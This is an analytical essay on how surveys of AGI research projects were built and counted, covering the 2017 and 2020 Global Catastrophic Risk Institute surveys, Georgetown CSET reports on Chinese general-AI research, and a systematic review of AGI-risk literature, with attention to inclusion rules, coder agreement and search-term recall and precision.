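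The enlarged list changed other findings too. A headline result in 2017 was that most projects publish open-source code. On the original list, 25 of the 45 projects do, but on the enlarged list only 32 of the 70 do. The most common type of stated goal also changed. On the original list, 23 projects had "intellectualist" goals, such as advancing knowledge, and 19 had "humanitarian" goals, meaning they wanted AGI to benefit humanity. On the enlarged list, 33 had humanitarian goals and 28 had intellectualist ones. The newly found projects also had fewer ties to the rest of the field, such as shared staff or parent organisations, so the field looks less like a single community than it did in the first survey.

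A few results barely changed between the two versions of the 2017 list. In each version, ten projects had identifiable military connections and most projects were not active on safety.

The fall in academic projects from 21 in 2017 to 15 in 2020 looks real, since the search method had almost no effect on the academic count. The 2020 survey attributes it mainly to project leaders leaving. For example, Itamar Arel left the DeSTIN project at the University of Tennessee for industry, and Stuart Shapiro of SNePS retired. Several of the remaining academic projects also had senior leaders, so its authors expected the number to keep falling.

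The rise in private corporations from 32 to 39 is less certain. The 2020 survey suggests that AGI research may have become profitable in the short term, which would make it much harder to regulate, though it also mentions the general boom in AI as a possible cause. The real rise may have been small, because the enlarged 2017 list could be missing projects that folded before anyone found them. If it is missing about eight, and most of those were also companies, they would account for nearly all of the increase.

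### What this does to the policy advice

The policy conclusions in both surveys depend on these proportions. In the first, Baum argued that the large number of academic projects gave research policy an important role, including review boards at universities. He also noted the number of corporate projects and the risk that they would put profit first. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues instead saw an "urgent need" to attend to how corporations govern AGI research, and a smaller role for review boards.

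Some AGI research moved from universities to companies between the 2017 and 2020 reports, but most of the apparent shift comes from projects that already existed in 2017 and were missing from Baum's sources. A system of university review boards would have reached 44% of the projects he knew about in 2017, but only 30% of those on the enlarged list for that year.

This matters less if policy should concentrate on large projects. None of the 39 new projects in the 2020 survey is larger than "medium" (roughly 15 to 30 full-time staff), and 25 of them have about five people or fewer. The first survey seems to have found every large project that qualified under the rules. If staff numbers matched the size categories, the 25 projects added to the 2017 list together had at most about 240 people. A government worried about who might build AGI first could reasonably have ignored most of them.

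The number of tiny companies matters more if a small group might build AGI with a clever idea, or if the aim is to write rules for every developer. It is also the number that depends most on where the institute's researchers looked. They recommend attention to larger projects, but allow for the possibility that a small, underfunded group "just happens to get lucky".

The advice on international agreements holds up better. The enlarged list added several countries, but the US and its allies still hosted most projects, including all the largest ones.

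### What public information can show

Searching public sources mainly in English makes it harder to find projects outside the English-speaking world. Large projects tend to have English websites whatever country they are in, but small companies, which the first survey missed, often don't. There could be many more small projects in those countries than either survey found.

Public statements are also an uncertain guide to projects' goals. Only three of the 72 projects gave profit as a goal, although 45 were at for-profit companies. The survey recorded a goal only if the project or its team stated it, so a company that advertised its AGI as a business product did not count as seeking profit unless it said so. This rule makes the coding easier to check, but the survey presumes that many more companies wanted to make money, and it suggests interviews as a way to learn more.

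The evidence about governments is weaker still. The surveys found no large government projects and no sign that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. But they acknowledge that their method could not have found a secret programme, which would leave no public trace.

The total of 37 countries depends on which partner organisations are counted. Project leaders were based in 23 of the countries, and the other 14 had only partner organisations. The Human Brain Project alone was present in 19 countries. The authors counted a partner only if the collaboration was formal enough, so they gave the cognitive architecture ACT-R no partner countries, although its website listed 110 collaborating institutions in 19 countries. Accepting joint publications would have added Mexico, Morocco and Zimbabwe, among others.

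Other people sometimes quote the figures without these qualifications. The Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, cited the 72 projects in 37 countries in a submission to the United Nations, while arguing that it is reasonable to assume that governments and corporations are in a "Great AGI Race". The survey is poor evidence for such a race. Fitzgerald and colleagues found only two projects based solely in a government, and thought the links between projects suggested an at least partly cooperative community.

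### Would other coders agree?

The authors describe their method as "fundamentally interpretive". Some judgements are easy, such as whether a university is academic, but others are harder. For example, DeepMind listed climate change as an important application of its work, which could be a humanitarian goal or an environmental one. The authors chose humanitarian because DeepMind mentioned climate change alongside other challenges facing humanity.

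Social scientists usually check this kind of coding by having two people do it independently and measuring how often they agree. Fitzgerald and colleagues report no such measure. Baum was the sole author of the first survey, so there may have been no second coder.

Two coders can count the same number of active AGI projects while disagreeing about which projects qualify. The three published groups of active, notable and other projects contain 180 candidates. Suppose two coders independently decided which of these were active AGI projects, and each chose 72. If they made the same decision about 144 candidates, or 80%, only 54 projects would be on both lists.

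Agreement of 80% is also less impressive than it sounds, because two people who each chose 72 names at random would agree about 52% of the time. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the result is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Nobody knows what the real figure would have been.

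The 2020 team compared its coding with Baum's from 2017, which is the closest thing to a check on the coding. The team changed 46 entries: 22 because the projects themselves had changed, 18 because the coding rules had, and six to correct errors or oversights. With 45 projects and eight entries each (counting lead and partner countries separately), the six corrections are under 2% of the total. This suggests that there were few careless mistakes, but it is weak evidence about the coders' judgement, because Baum worked on both surveys and the team could see the earlier answers. The comparison also covers only the details of projects already on the list, not the harder decision of which projects belong there.

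Readers can check some of the work themselves, because the appendices explain the coding of each project and cite sources for it. The authors invite people to look at the evidence and reach their own conclusions. A reader could code a sample of the 180 candidates without looking at the published answers, then compare the two sets to supply the missing measure of agreement.

### No later edition

The institute does not appear to have repeated the survey since 2020, so the most recent count under its rules is more than two years older than ChatGPT. As of July 2026, Baum's *Publications* page listed the two surveys and no later one, and the institute's *Publications* page showed none in November 2025. Baum has since published a 2025 paper on whether large language models could take over the world, a technology that the deep-learning rule mostly kept out of the surveys.

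## Borderline cases in the 2020 survey

Fitzgerald and colleagues explained their difficult decisions in the appendices to their 2020 survey. For each of the 69 "other notable projects", they said why they had considered it and why they left it out. They judged 40 of the 69 inactive, 29 not AGI, and 15 not research and development (R&D), with some projects in more than one of these groups. They also briefly described the 39 candidates that had little more than an AGI label.

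A candidate project's label (what it calls itself), ambition (what the people behind it want to build) and activity (the work they do) can conflict. A company that does no research can advertise a chatbot as AGI, and a scientist who wants to build AGI can work on customer-service software. In such cases, the authors had to decide which kind of evidence to rely on.

### Large laboratories

Several technology companies had AI laboratories that did a little work on AGI, or at least talked about it. The authors included four of the five below:

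| Laboratory | Evidence for | Evidence against | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Brain | Its researchers had worked with DeepMind on AGI | It worked mainly on machine learning | Out |
| Microsoft Research AI | It wanted to develop "a more general, flexible artificial intelligence" | Much of its work was not specifically about AGI | In |
| Uber AI Labs | It grew out of a start-up based on Gary Marcus's ideas for AGI | The authors could not identify its goals | In |
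| Tencent AI Lab | Tencent reported in 2019 that a game-playing agent would help it advance towards AGI | Its website did not mention an interest in AGI | In |
| Baidu Research | It claimed in 2018 to be working on AGI | By 2020 AGI did not seem to be a significant theme | In |

The 2020 survey excluded Google Brain as "Not sufficiently focused on AGI". By that standard, it should probably have excluded Microsoft Research AI too. For laboratories with mixed aims, the survey based a project's size on the AGI part of its work. This is presumably why it put Microsoft's laboratory, which brought together more than 100 researchers, in the category for about 30 to 50 full-time staff. It could have included Google Brain on the same terms, counting only its AGI work.

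The best defence of leaving out Google Brain is that it did its AGI research with DeepMind, which was already on the list. The survey also excluded deep-learning groups unless they said they were trying to build AGI. Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent had all said something of the kind, if sometimes vaguely, but the survey cites no such statement from Google Brain. A rule based on public statements explains these decisions better than the survey's stated reason, that AGI was not Google Brain's main focus, because AGI was not the main focus at Baidu or Tencent either.

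Under a rule like that, inclusion depends heavily on a company's choice of words. Tencent's statement was about Juewu, an agent that had beaten top players of the video game *Honor of Kings*. If Tencent had announced the same result without mentioning AGI, its laboratory might not have made the list.

The 2020 survey also uses different units for different companies. It lists the entire laboratory for Microsoft, Uber, Tencent and Baidu, but for Facebook it lists only CommAI, a project within Facebook AI Research to develop "general-purpose artificial agents".

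### What the leaders want

Salesforce's Einstein project applies AI to customer service. Fitzgerald and colleagues considered it because its chief scientist, Richard Socher, reportedly wanted to build AGI, but they found no AGI R&D and left it out. Leaving it out seems right, because if a leader's ambition were enough, a company could join the list by hiring someone and leave it when that person resigned, without any change in its work.

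But the survey seems to have been less strict with Uber. Uber AI Labs began in 2016, when Uber bought the start-up Geometric Intelligence, which drew on Marcus's ideas for AGI, especially ways to learn from less data than deep learning needs. The entry for Uber describes no AGI research after the purchase and quotes no statement about AGI from the company. Marcus also led Robust AI, which said it was building an "industrial-grade cognitive engine" for robots. The survey left out Robust AI as "Not explicitly AGI", although on its evidence Uber was no more explicit.

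NNAISENSE, a Swiss company, is a better example of ambition backed by other evidence. Its chief scientist, Jürgen Schmidhuber, has written that his main goal since the age of about 15 has been to build an AI smarter than himself and then retire. The company's stated mission, to build neural networks for inspecting and controlling industrial processes, was much more modest. On this evidence it looks a lot like Einstein. However, one of its co-founders had the title Director of Artificial General Intelligence and had worked on Animats, a project to build AGI modelled on animal intelligence. The title suggests that the company shared Schmidhuber's aim, and the work on Animats suggests that someone there knew how to pursue it.

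### Brain research

The 2020 survey includes three large brain-research projects: Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project and the China Brain Project. The US government's BRAIN Initiative was considered because it was "similar to Blue Brain", but was excluded as "Focused on basic neuroscience, not the development of an AGI". Israel Brain Technologies and Japan's Brain/MINDS were excluded for the same reason.

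Blue Brain could also be described as basic neuroscience. Its stated goal was to build detailed digital simulations of the mouse brain, and it justified this by pointing to medicine, computing, robotics and a better understanding of the brain. It did not say it was trying to build AGI.

Still, the distinction between Blue Brain and the BRAIN Initiative is defensible. The survey counts a brain emulation as a type of AGI, and Blue Brain was building simulations that could one day become an emulation. The BRAIN Initiative was developing ways to observe how brain cells and circuits interact. Even perfect observations would not be able to think, though they would help someone build a simulation.

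The survey also seems to have applied this distinction consistently. For example, it considered an older simulation by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, on a scale similar to the whole human brain, and excluded it only because the project appeared to be inactive. The weak point is deciding how far from AGI a project can be and still count. A working simulation of a mouse brain would be a remarkable achievement, but it is not obvious that it would reason across a wide enough range of domains to qualify.

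The 2020 survey included the China Brain Project partly because its leader, Mu-Ming Poo, had written that learning from the brain was a promising way to build "stronger and more general machine intelligence". The project planned to work on robots as well as neuroscience. The survey found no website for it and classed it as small.

The survey was less consistent about models of human thinking. ACT-R and 4CAPS both came from Carnegie Mellon University, and researchers used both to explain how people think. The survey includes ACT-R, even though the project's website presented it purely as academic research. The appendix excludes 4CAPS as "Not R&D; not AGI", which could apply almost equally well to ACT-R. Inactivity would have been a better reason to exclude 4CAPS, which the survey elsewhere gives as an example of an inactive project.

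### Safety research, chips and tools

Fitzgerald and colleagues left out MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, because both focused on making advanced AI safe and not on developing an AGI. They classify both as "not R&D", which is confusing because both do research. They mean that neither does R&D aimed at building an AGI.

An interest in safety did not disqualify anyone who also wanted to build AGI. Big Mother, a British nonprofit that wanted to build a "maximally-safe" superintelligent machine, is on the list. MIRI is closer to the boundary than the Berkeley centre because part of its mission was to develop tools for designing general-purpose AI systems. Such tools might help someone build AGI sooner, whatever MIRI intended.

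The survey treated computer chips in much the same way. The Tianjic chip, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, can run both ordinary neural networks and ones that imitate the brain more closely. Its designers said they wanted "to stimulate AGI development", and the survey considered it because of that goal but excluded it as "Hardware focused". The survey also excluded Neurogrid, a Stanford system for running brain simulations cheaply, and IBM's brain-inspired chips because they were "hardware development related to AGI, not AGI itself".

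This boundary is sensible for a list of people trying to build AGI, but it would be a bad one for a list of everyone whose work might bring AGI closer. For example, a government that wanted to slow AGI down might learn more from a list of chip designers than from a list of hobbyists with code on GitHub.

The boundary is less clear for software tools and for organisations that support other people's research. The 2020 survey excluded the Cognitive Systems Toolkit, from Brazil, as a set of tools that others could use to develop AGI, but included Brain Simulator II, whose maker describes it as a neural simulator "for AGI research and development". It excluded Carboncopies, a San Francisco nonprofit that supports scientists in fields related to brain emulation, as "Not explicitly AGI; not R&D". But it included the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Tokyo nonprofit that also says it exists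 to support and promote research. The initiative had some claim to inclusion because it published code and said that it hoped to see AGI by around 2030.

### Too little evidence

The 2020 survey searched carefully for AGI projects at seven large companies (Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter) and found none. It acknowledged that the search might have missed a project at Apple, which had a reputation for secrecy and a minimal website about its AI work. Finding no sign of AGI research at Apple is therefore much weaker evidence of its absence than the same result would be for a university group that publishes everything.

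The 2020 survey excluded Covariant and Araya for a different reason, which was a lack of information. Covariant's Peter Chen had described the company as trying to work out how to "build general AI for robotics", but the survey found "Not enough information to determine AGI research". Araya, founded by Ryota Kanai, said that it wanted to develop artificial consciousness and "strong AI technologies", but there was "Not enough information to establish a focus on AGI".

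In these two cases, the survey found information whose meaning was unclear. It used the label "unspecified" when a project's military connections could not be determined, but had no such category for whether a project belonged on the list, so the undecided cases were grouped with the rejected ones. A separate list of "possible AGI projects" would have been more informative.

The survey included some projects on equally thin evidence. Astrum, a Canadian company, said it was "dedicated to making AGI a reality within the next decade", but its founder had taken a job elsewhere, possibly leaving it with no full-time employees. Drayker, in Brazil, had one visible team member and no public code, and planned to finish its first main projects between 2027 and 2030. Olbrain, in India, wanted to build AGI for robots, which sounds similar to Covariant's aim. All three used the term AGI, and it seems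 that using the term often determined whether a project with poor evidence of activity was included.

### Labels without work

The survey did not count some projects because their AGI label was too implausible. Its appendix of 39 candidates includes a program that plays checkers and a code library for handling dates and times. The developers of both had tagged them as AGI on GitHub, or appeared to have done so, but the survey detected no AGI in either. The appendix also includes chatbots, reading lists, a personal blog and two pieces of undergraduate work.

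Fitzgerald and colleagues describe most of the 39 as small corporate projects, but 31 of them link to GitHub, and most of those are the work of individuals. One person is responsible for three of them. Very few of the 39 look like secretive companies that might really be building AGI.

Medsis, a medical technology firm, and Sigmind, which works on computer vision, mentioned AGI in their Crunchbase profiles but not on their own websites. Three other companies, whose websites no longer worked, had claimed on Crunchbase to combine "cognitive computing" with AGI, one to develop medical treatments, one to manage investments and one to provide a computing framework. Profiles like these could well have been written for investors.

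The hardest case among them is Lisa, an assistant that the company AI Machine advertised as true AGI and "NOT a domain specific AI Bot". Lisa is in the appendix, but a similar product, Nigel, is on the main list. Nigel resembled assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and the Oregon company behind it, Kimera, announced it in 2016 as "the first commercially deployable artificial general intelligence technology". Kimera published no code for Nigel. The company had a cryptocurrency, NigelCoins, which people could earn by producing sensor data.

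The published evidence does not show that the 2020 survey applied the same rule to Lisa and Nigel. In both entries, the case for AGI rests on the company's claims. The best defence of treating them differently is that AI Machine said Lisa used techniques "from the leading AI Research Labs", which suggests it was applying other people's research, while Kimera presented Nigel as its own technology and had a presence in seven countries. A survey of risk can reasonably include a company like Kimera, even if it is probably exaggerating.

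Nigel was also on the 2017 list, as were the laboratories at Microsoft, Uber, Tencent and Baidu. Covariant, Araya, Robust AI and Lisa were all new candidates in 2020. It may therefore have been easier to stay on the list than to get onto it, although Astrum and Drayker were also new and were included. Anyone who updates a survey like this should recheck the old entries as if they were new, because a generous decision can otherwise last for years.

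### Two kinds of mistake

A survey can include a project that is not working on AGI or leave out one that is. Stricter inclusion rules reduce the first mistake but usually increase the second.

In a survey of risk, leaving out an important project is generally worse than including a minor one. A policymaker who sees Astrum on the list can look into it and soon decide that it doesn't need much attention, but has no reason to look into Google Brain if it isn't listed. In 2017 researchers at Google, several of them in Google Brain, had introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Google Brain was probably the survey's most serious omission, whatever the merits of the reasons for leaving it out.

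Wrongly including projects can still make a race to build AGI look more crowded than it is, and waste the time of anyone who tries to contact or regulate everyone on the list. The survey limits both problems by giving each project's size. It classes 30 of the 72 as small, with roughly five or fewer full-time staff, so readers can easily set those aside.

For a history of who was trying to build AGI and when, wrongly including a project is usually worse than wrongly omitting one, because it means crediting people with an aim they did not have. Six of the 72 projects in the survey belonged to public corporations, but only DeepMind and Facebook's CommAI would remain if the four doubtful laboratories were removed. A historian who accepted all six might conclude that AGI had become a common goal at large technology companies by 2020, when some of these companies had only mentioned it.

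Historians also have more time to correct omissions. If a project turns out to matter, people will probably find it through its papers and former employees, as they would with Google Brain. But an obscure project, such as one run by a single person, may be lost for good if nobody records it before its website disappears, so a historian interested in amateurs might prefer a more inclusive list.

### Counting again

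Fitzgerald and colleagues published the candidates they rejected, so readers can tell whether a missing project was never found or was found and excluded. Apple, for example, is not among the 72 projects listed, but the appendix gives what they found about it and why that wasn't enough to include it.

The table shows how the total of 72 changes if a reader reverses some of these decisions, one at a time. It assumes that candidates were active unless the survey says otherwise.

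| Change to the list | Effect | New total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add Google Brain | +1 | 73 |
| Remove the laboratories at Microsoft, Uber, Tencent and Baidu | −4 | 68 |
| Remove Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project | −2 | 70 |
| Add the BRAIN Initiative, Brain/MINDS and Israel Brain Technologies | +3 | 75 |
| Add MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI | +2 | 74 |
| Add Tianjic, Neurogrid and the brain-inspired chips from IBM and Intel | +4 | 76 |
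| Add Covariant and Araya | +2 | 74 |

Both removals together would lower the total to 66, and all the additions would raise it to 84. These changes are fairly small, at least compared with the effect of adding every project with an AGI label.

Some of the survey's other findings depend more on the borderline cases. Removing the two brain projects would eliminate two of the four largest projects on the list. Removing Baidu and Tencent would reduce the number of projects led from China from five to three. The survey also reported that the US took part in six of the nine projects with Chinese involvement, and suggested that the relationship was more cooperative than competitive. Without Baidu and Tencent, the figure would be four of seven, which weakens that point. However, the American participation in those two projects consisted of an office that each company had opened in the US, which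 is weak evidence that the two countries were working together.

Readers can recount the projects more reliably under a stricter rule than under a looser one, because the survey documents all 72 projects on its list but its lists of rejected candidates are incomplete. A reader who wants to count safety research can add MIRI and the Berkeley centre, but will miss any other safety groups that the survey did not record. An artificial-life simulator called project-origin also appears in both appendices by mistake, with different reasons for excluding it, so there are 179 separate candidates, not 180.

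The recount that would matter most today would add every deep-learning group with broad aims, for readers who think the survey should have included them. These lists don't allow it because the survey did not collect those groups' names.

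## Surveys that select by search terms or research topic

Fitzgerald and colleagues decided case by case whether each project was working towards AGI. Other researchers choose a list of research topics or search terms in advance and look for whatever matches, so the list in effect defines AGI. This is quick to apply, but a badly chosen topic can bring in many organisations with no interest in AGI, and a missing synonym can leave out much of the literature.

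### Three paths to "general" AI in China

In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) tried to find out who in China was working towards "general" AI. They wrote the report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They use "general AI" to mean broadly capable software that works autonomously in unfamiliar circumstances, whether or not it resembles a human mind.

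They reject the term AGI because people associate it too closely with human intelligence. They argue partly from the usual Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which puts "general" before "artificial intelligence" and so suggests AI that is general rather than an artificial copy of human "general intelligence". This is a lot to infer from word order, and some of the Chinese researchers they cite do compare AI with people. For example, a laboratory head at Alibaba wanted to bring a model to "a level close to human beings" on the way to general AI.

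Hannas and colleagues count three areas of research:

- Mainstream machine learning, including large language models.
- Brain-inspired AI, including work on mapping the brain's connections and emulating whole brains.
- Brain-computer interfaces, which might one day combine human and machine intelligence, together with chips modelled on the brain.

An organisation had to work in at least one of these areas. The authors also considered its professional status, accomplishments, publications and declarations of intent, using Chinese internet sources that they judged reliable. They do not say how much of each was enough.

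They list ten organisations for each area. That makes 30 entries but only 29 organisations, because the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation appears twice. They presumably decided to stop at ten, since finding exactly ten in every area would be an unlikely coincidence. They call the result a "seed list" for a future monitoring system and say that it is not exhaustive, so citing 30 as the number of Chinese organisations pursuing general AI would be a mistake.

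The survey describes all of them as "pursuing general AI", which fits some much better than others. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence wants to create a "general intelligent agent" and planned for a staff of one thousand. Bohai University is on the list because of one professor, Liu Kai, who chairs sessions of China's annual AGI conference. A centre at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai uses brain-computer interfaces to treat depression and similar illnesses. One of its directors has written about the role of such interfaces in general AI, but the centre's entry mentions no interest in general AI.

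### Thirty entries and five projects

The 2020 survey found only five projects led from China. They appear to be Baidu Research, Tencent AI Lab, the China Brain Project, the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence and He4o, a project on GitHub. All except He4o have some counterpart on the Georgetown list, so the surveys differ mainly in what else they include. The table accounts for the difference between the two totals.

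| Change | Main cause | Entries left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Georgetown list | | 30 |
| Count the Institute of Automation once | Unit of counting | 29 |
| Remove the nine other groups working on brain-computer interfaces or brain-like chips | Definition | 20 |
| Remove eight brain-science and machine-learning groups with no clear aim of building AGI | Definition | 12 |
| Merge three centres linked to the China Brain Project | Unit of counting | 10 |
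| Remove Alibaba, Huawei and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | Date | 7 |
| Remove three organisations that the 2020 search may have missed | Language or oversight | 4 |
| Add He4o | Definition | 5 |

This is a rough reconstruction. The causes overlap, and some of the organisations could reasonably go in a different row.

Seventeen of the removals come from differences in definition. Fitzgerald and colleagues were looking for attempts to build AGI, while Hannas and colleagues were looking for research that might lead to it. The 2020 survey left out the Tianjic chip because it was hardware, but the Georgetown list includes the Tsinghua University centre that designed it. Brain-computer interfaces are even further from the 2020 definition, because a device that helps a person think faster need not make any machine more general. Such a device could still count for Hannas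 and colleagues, who care about anything that increases the "cognitive power" available to China.

Whether a survey counts projects or organisations matters most for brain research. The 2020 survey counts Mu-Ming Poo's China Brain Project as one project. The Georgetown survey lists organisations, so it has separate entries for two centres that Poo directs or oversees and for a Beijing institute that works under the project's guidance.

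Several companies announced their interest in AGI in the two years between the reports. Huawei formally entered the field in May 2021, when it agreed to help build a "general artificial intelligence" platform in Wuhan. Fitzgerald and colleagues looked for an AGI project at Alibaba in 2020 and found none, but in June 2021 the company's research academy announced the goal of building the world's leading AGI model. Alibaba's chief executive has since called AGI "a certainty" and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal, according to the Jamestown Foundation (2025).

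The effect of language is harder to isolate. The 2020 team searched mainly in English, while Hannas and colleagues relied on Chinese sources. An English search could plausibly miss the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2018 to work towards "strong artificial intelligence". The absence of Horizon Robotics from the 2020 list looks more like an ordinary oversight, because the company opened a "General AI Lab" in California in 2018 and its job advertisements, apparently in English, gave its mission as building AGI.

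Reading Chinese did not protect the Georgetown authors from oversights either. When they ranked Chinese organisations by the number of AI papers published in 2020, a school at Wuhan University came second. It had been first in 2015, and they were surprised to see it at all. They had also missed the announcement of the Wuhan platform at the time. (The ranking covers AI papers of every kind, so it does not show that the school was working on AGI.)

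They also looked again at Xiamen University, where an earlier AGI project had ended and which Baum had dropped from the 2017 survey. They found a visiting post held by Ben Goertzel, papers written with Tencent and other companies, and a professor who said the key to AGI was solving AI's tendency to forget old skills when it learns new ones. They did not find a "hot" AGI programme, but they thought this was probably "a distinction without a difference". That may be reasonable for a monitoring system, but a survey of AGI projects has to establish whether a project exists.

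### Later counts by the same group

*China's Cognitive AI Research*, published by Georgetown's CSET in July 2023, examines Chinese papers on a dozen topics, such as memory, common-sense reasoning and learning from few examples, that the researchers thought might help AI overcome its limitations. They searched for these topics in Chinese and English, and experts removed papers that seemed irrelevant or routine. This left 850 papers, mostly from 2018 to 2022, by authors at 370 Chinese institutions.

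The figure of 370 is not a reliable count of Chinese AGI efforts. The institutions averaged 3.9 papers each, and a university can easily produce four papers on memory or computer vision without trying to build a general system.

CSET treats the results as support for its earlier list. Of the 20 organisations from the 2022 report that it describes as having an AGI focus, 17 reappear, with an average of 25.2 papers each. But this is not an independent check, because the researchers found some of the papers by searching for scientists they had identified in previous work and by looking at the websites of Chinese AI institutes. They also acknowledge that outsiders cannot reproduce the expert judgements about which papers to include.

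The 2022 list had 29 organisations, but the later study refers to 20, probably because it excludes the groups listed only for brain-computer interfaces or chips. Removing those groups leaves exactly 20. The researchers had meanwhile found 4,078 Chinese papers on brain-computer interfaces, but only a few focused specifically on AGI. They moved the subject to a separate study. Their evidence suggests that looking for work on brain-computer interfaces was a poor way to find AGI research.

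The group's terminology has also changed. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "general artificial intelligence" and defines it by human skill at most or all tasks. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, December 2025) uses "AGI" and defines it as AI with the same cognitive abilities as a human. The 2022 report rejected this association with human intelligence.

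The December 2025 report concentrates on embodiment, one of the dozen topics in the 2023 study. Embodied AI is AI that learns and acts through a body, such as a robot, a drone or a simulated agent. The report counts papers on it by researchers in China from January 2022 to September 2025. Tsinghua University published the most, with 43, followed by Peking University with 26. The only company among the 25 institutions with the most papers was China Unicom, a state-owned telecommunications business, although one district of Beijing alone has 297 embodied AI companies. Counting papers is therefore nearly useless for finding companies, though it does show which universities are active.

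It is also debatable whether embodied AI belongs in a survey of AGI. There is some good evidence that it does, since a 2024 Chinese standards document grades embodied systems in stages that end with AGI, and several leading Chinese scientists call embodiment a path to AGI. But Hannas and colleagues concede that embodiment will not automatically lead to AGI and that much of the work may simply produce better robots. In the subtitle of *Embodied AI*, a report from the German think tank MERICS, Chang, Arcesati and Junusova (2026) present the same field as a way for China to transform its robotics industry.

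### A systematic review of AGI risks

Search terms matter most in a systematic review, in which researchers follow a preset procedure to try to find every study relevant to a question. McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) reviewed journal articles on AGI risk in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* and included 16.

They followed PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses), a guideline under which reviewers report where they searched, which search terms they used, what rules they applied and how many records they dropped at each stage. PRISMA does not specify which search terms to use, so two teams can both follow it and find very different sets of articles.

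On 26 August 2020, McLean and colleagues searched three databases for English-language articles that contained at least one term from each of these groups:

| Group | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| Type of AI | artificial general intelligence, artificial superintelligence, strong AI, technological singularity, technological explosion |
| Risk | safety, risk\*, danger\*, threat\*, accident\*, security, unintended behaviour, societal impacts, value\* |

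An asterisk allows any ending, so "risk\*" also matches "risks" and "risky". The published string has no brackets to separate the two groups of terms. Some databases process AND before OR, and in those the string would return nearly every article that contains the word "risk". The small number of results implies that the original search did group the terms, but a reader who wants to repeat it has to infer this.

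The search and the later screening went as follows:

| Stage | Change | Articles left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found in Scopus (61), Web of Science (58) and the ACM database (17) | | 136 |
| Duplicates | −39 | 97 |
| Title and abstract did not meet the rules | −80 | 17 |
| Full text did not meet the rules | −6 | 11 |
| Added after checking 18 candidates from the bibliographies | +5 | 16 |

The survey included only peer-reviewed journal articles about the risks of AI with at least human-level intelligence. It excluded commentaries on different viewpoints and articles that were only about narrow AI, how to engineer AGI or when AGI would arrive. Half of the 16 included articles are philosophical discussions, so separating them from commentaries required judgment.

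The rules on format probably excluded more of the important work than the rules on subject. McLean and colleagues left out books, conference papers, preprints, reviews, editorials and reports published outside journals. They repeatedly cite Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Baum's 2017 survey, but neither could be among the 16. Fewer than a third of the 314 sources in an earlier review of catastrophic AGI risk were peer-reviewed journal articles.

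McLean and colleagues conclude that there is a "dearth" of peer-reviewed work on AGI risk. Their figures support this for journals but are weaker evidence about peer-reviewed research in general because, as they acknowledge, computer scientists routinely publish new research in peer-reviewed conference proceedings.

### Work that uses other words

Even a journal article on exactly the right subject could escape the search if its author preferred different vocabulary. Suppose that each phrase below is the only part of an article's record that could match:

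| Phrase | Found? |
| --- | --- |
| The risks of artificial superintelligence | Yes |
| The risks of superintelligence | No |
| The risks of an intelligence explosion | No |
| The dangers of human-level machine intelligence | No |
| The safety of advanced AI | No |
| Strong AI and the value of art | Yes |

The omission of the third phrase is surprising, since McLean and colleagues write about an "intelligence explosion" in their introduction but searched for "technological explosion" instead. The last phrase shows the opposite problem, because an article about whether machines can appreciate art may have nothing to do with risk.

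The authors noticed that the vocabulary varied a lot, with the articles they kept using terms such as "superintelligent agents" and "powerful general artificial intelligence". The search could find such an article only if the article also used one of the five listed terms. Otherwise, the authors had to find it in a bibliography.

Vocabulary may also explain a gap in their results. They found no research on military risks and suggest that such work is either secret or not focused on risk. But an article about the dangers of "autonomous weapons" may not use any of the five terms for AI, so the search would miss it even if it was public and entirely about risk.

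Translation creates further problems. The 2022 Georgetown report ends with a bilingual list of keywords for monitoring Chinese research. It translates "embodiment" as *tixian*, an everyday verb meaning roughly "reflect" or "show". The Chinese sources in the group's 2025 report use *jushen* instead. A search for *tixian* would therefore return many irrelevant papers and miss most of the papers on embodied AI. The list also includes "relative strength index", a measure used by stock traders, probably because it has the same abbreviation as "recursive self-improvement".

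Even a correctly translated search term can be ambiguous. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes China's five-year plan of March 2026, which calls for exploring paths to AGI and for promoting "general-purpose large models". The Chinese text uses *tongyong* for "general" in both phrases. A search for that word alone would return both uses, while a search for the full Chinese term for AGI would miss developers who describe their models only as general-purpose.

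### Finding everything and finding only what matters

Information scientists judge a search by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of all relevant papers that the search finds, and precision is the share of the papers it finds that are relevant. Adding search terms never lowers recall, but it usually lowers precision.

Suppose a database contains 100 relevant papers on AGI risk. Of these, 40 use the term "AGI", another 30 say only "superintelligence", and the last 30 say only "advanced AI". The wider terms also bring in irrelevant papers:

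| Search terms | Papers found | Relevant | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI | 50 | 40 | 40% | 80% |
| AGI or superintelligence | 100 | 70 | 70% | 70% |
| AGI, superintelligence or advanced AI | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% |

Adding "superintelligence" is clearly worthwhile, since it brings in 30 relevant papers and only 20 irrelevant ones. Adding "advanced AI" brings in the last 30 relevant papers along with 870 irrelevant ones. If checking an abstract takes two minutes, the researchers would spend 30 hours on these 900 papers, or an hour for each relevant one.

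McLean and colleagues' search found 97 distinct articles, of which 11 met their eligibility rules, a precision of about 11%. They found another five eligible articles in bibliographies, so the search had found 69% of the 16 they eventually identified. Its true recall was probably lower, because they would have missed any relevant article that the search did not find and none of the eligible articles cited.

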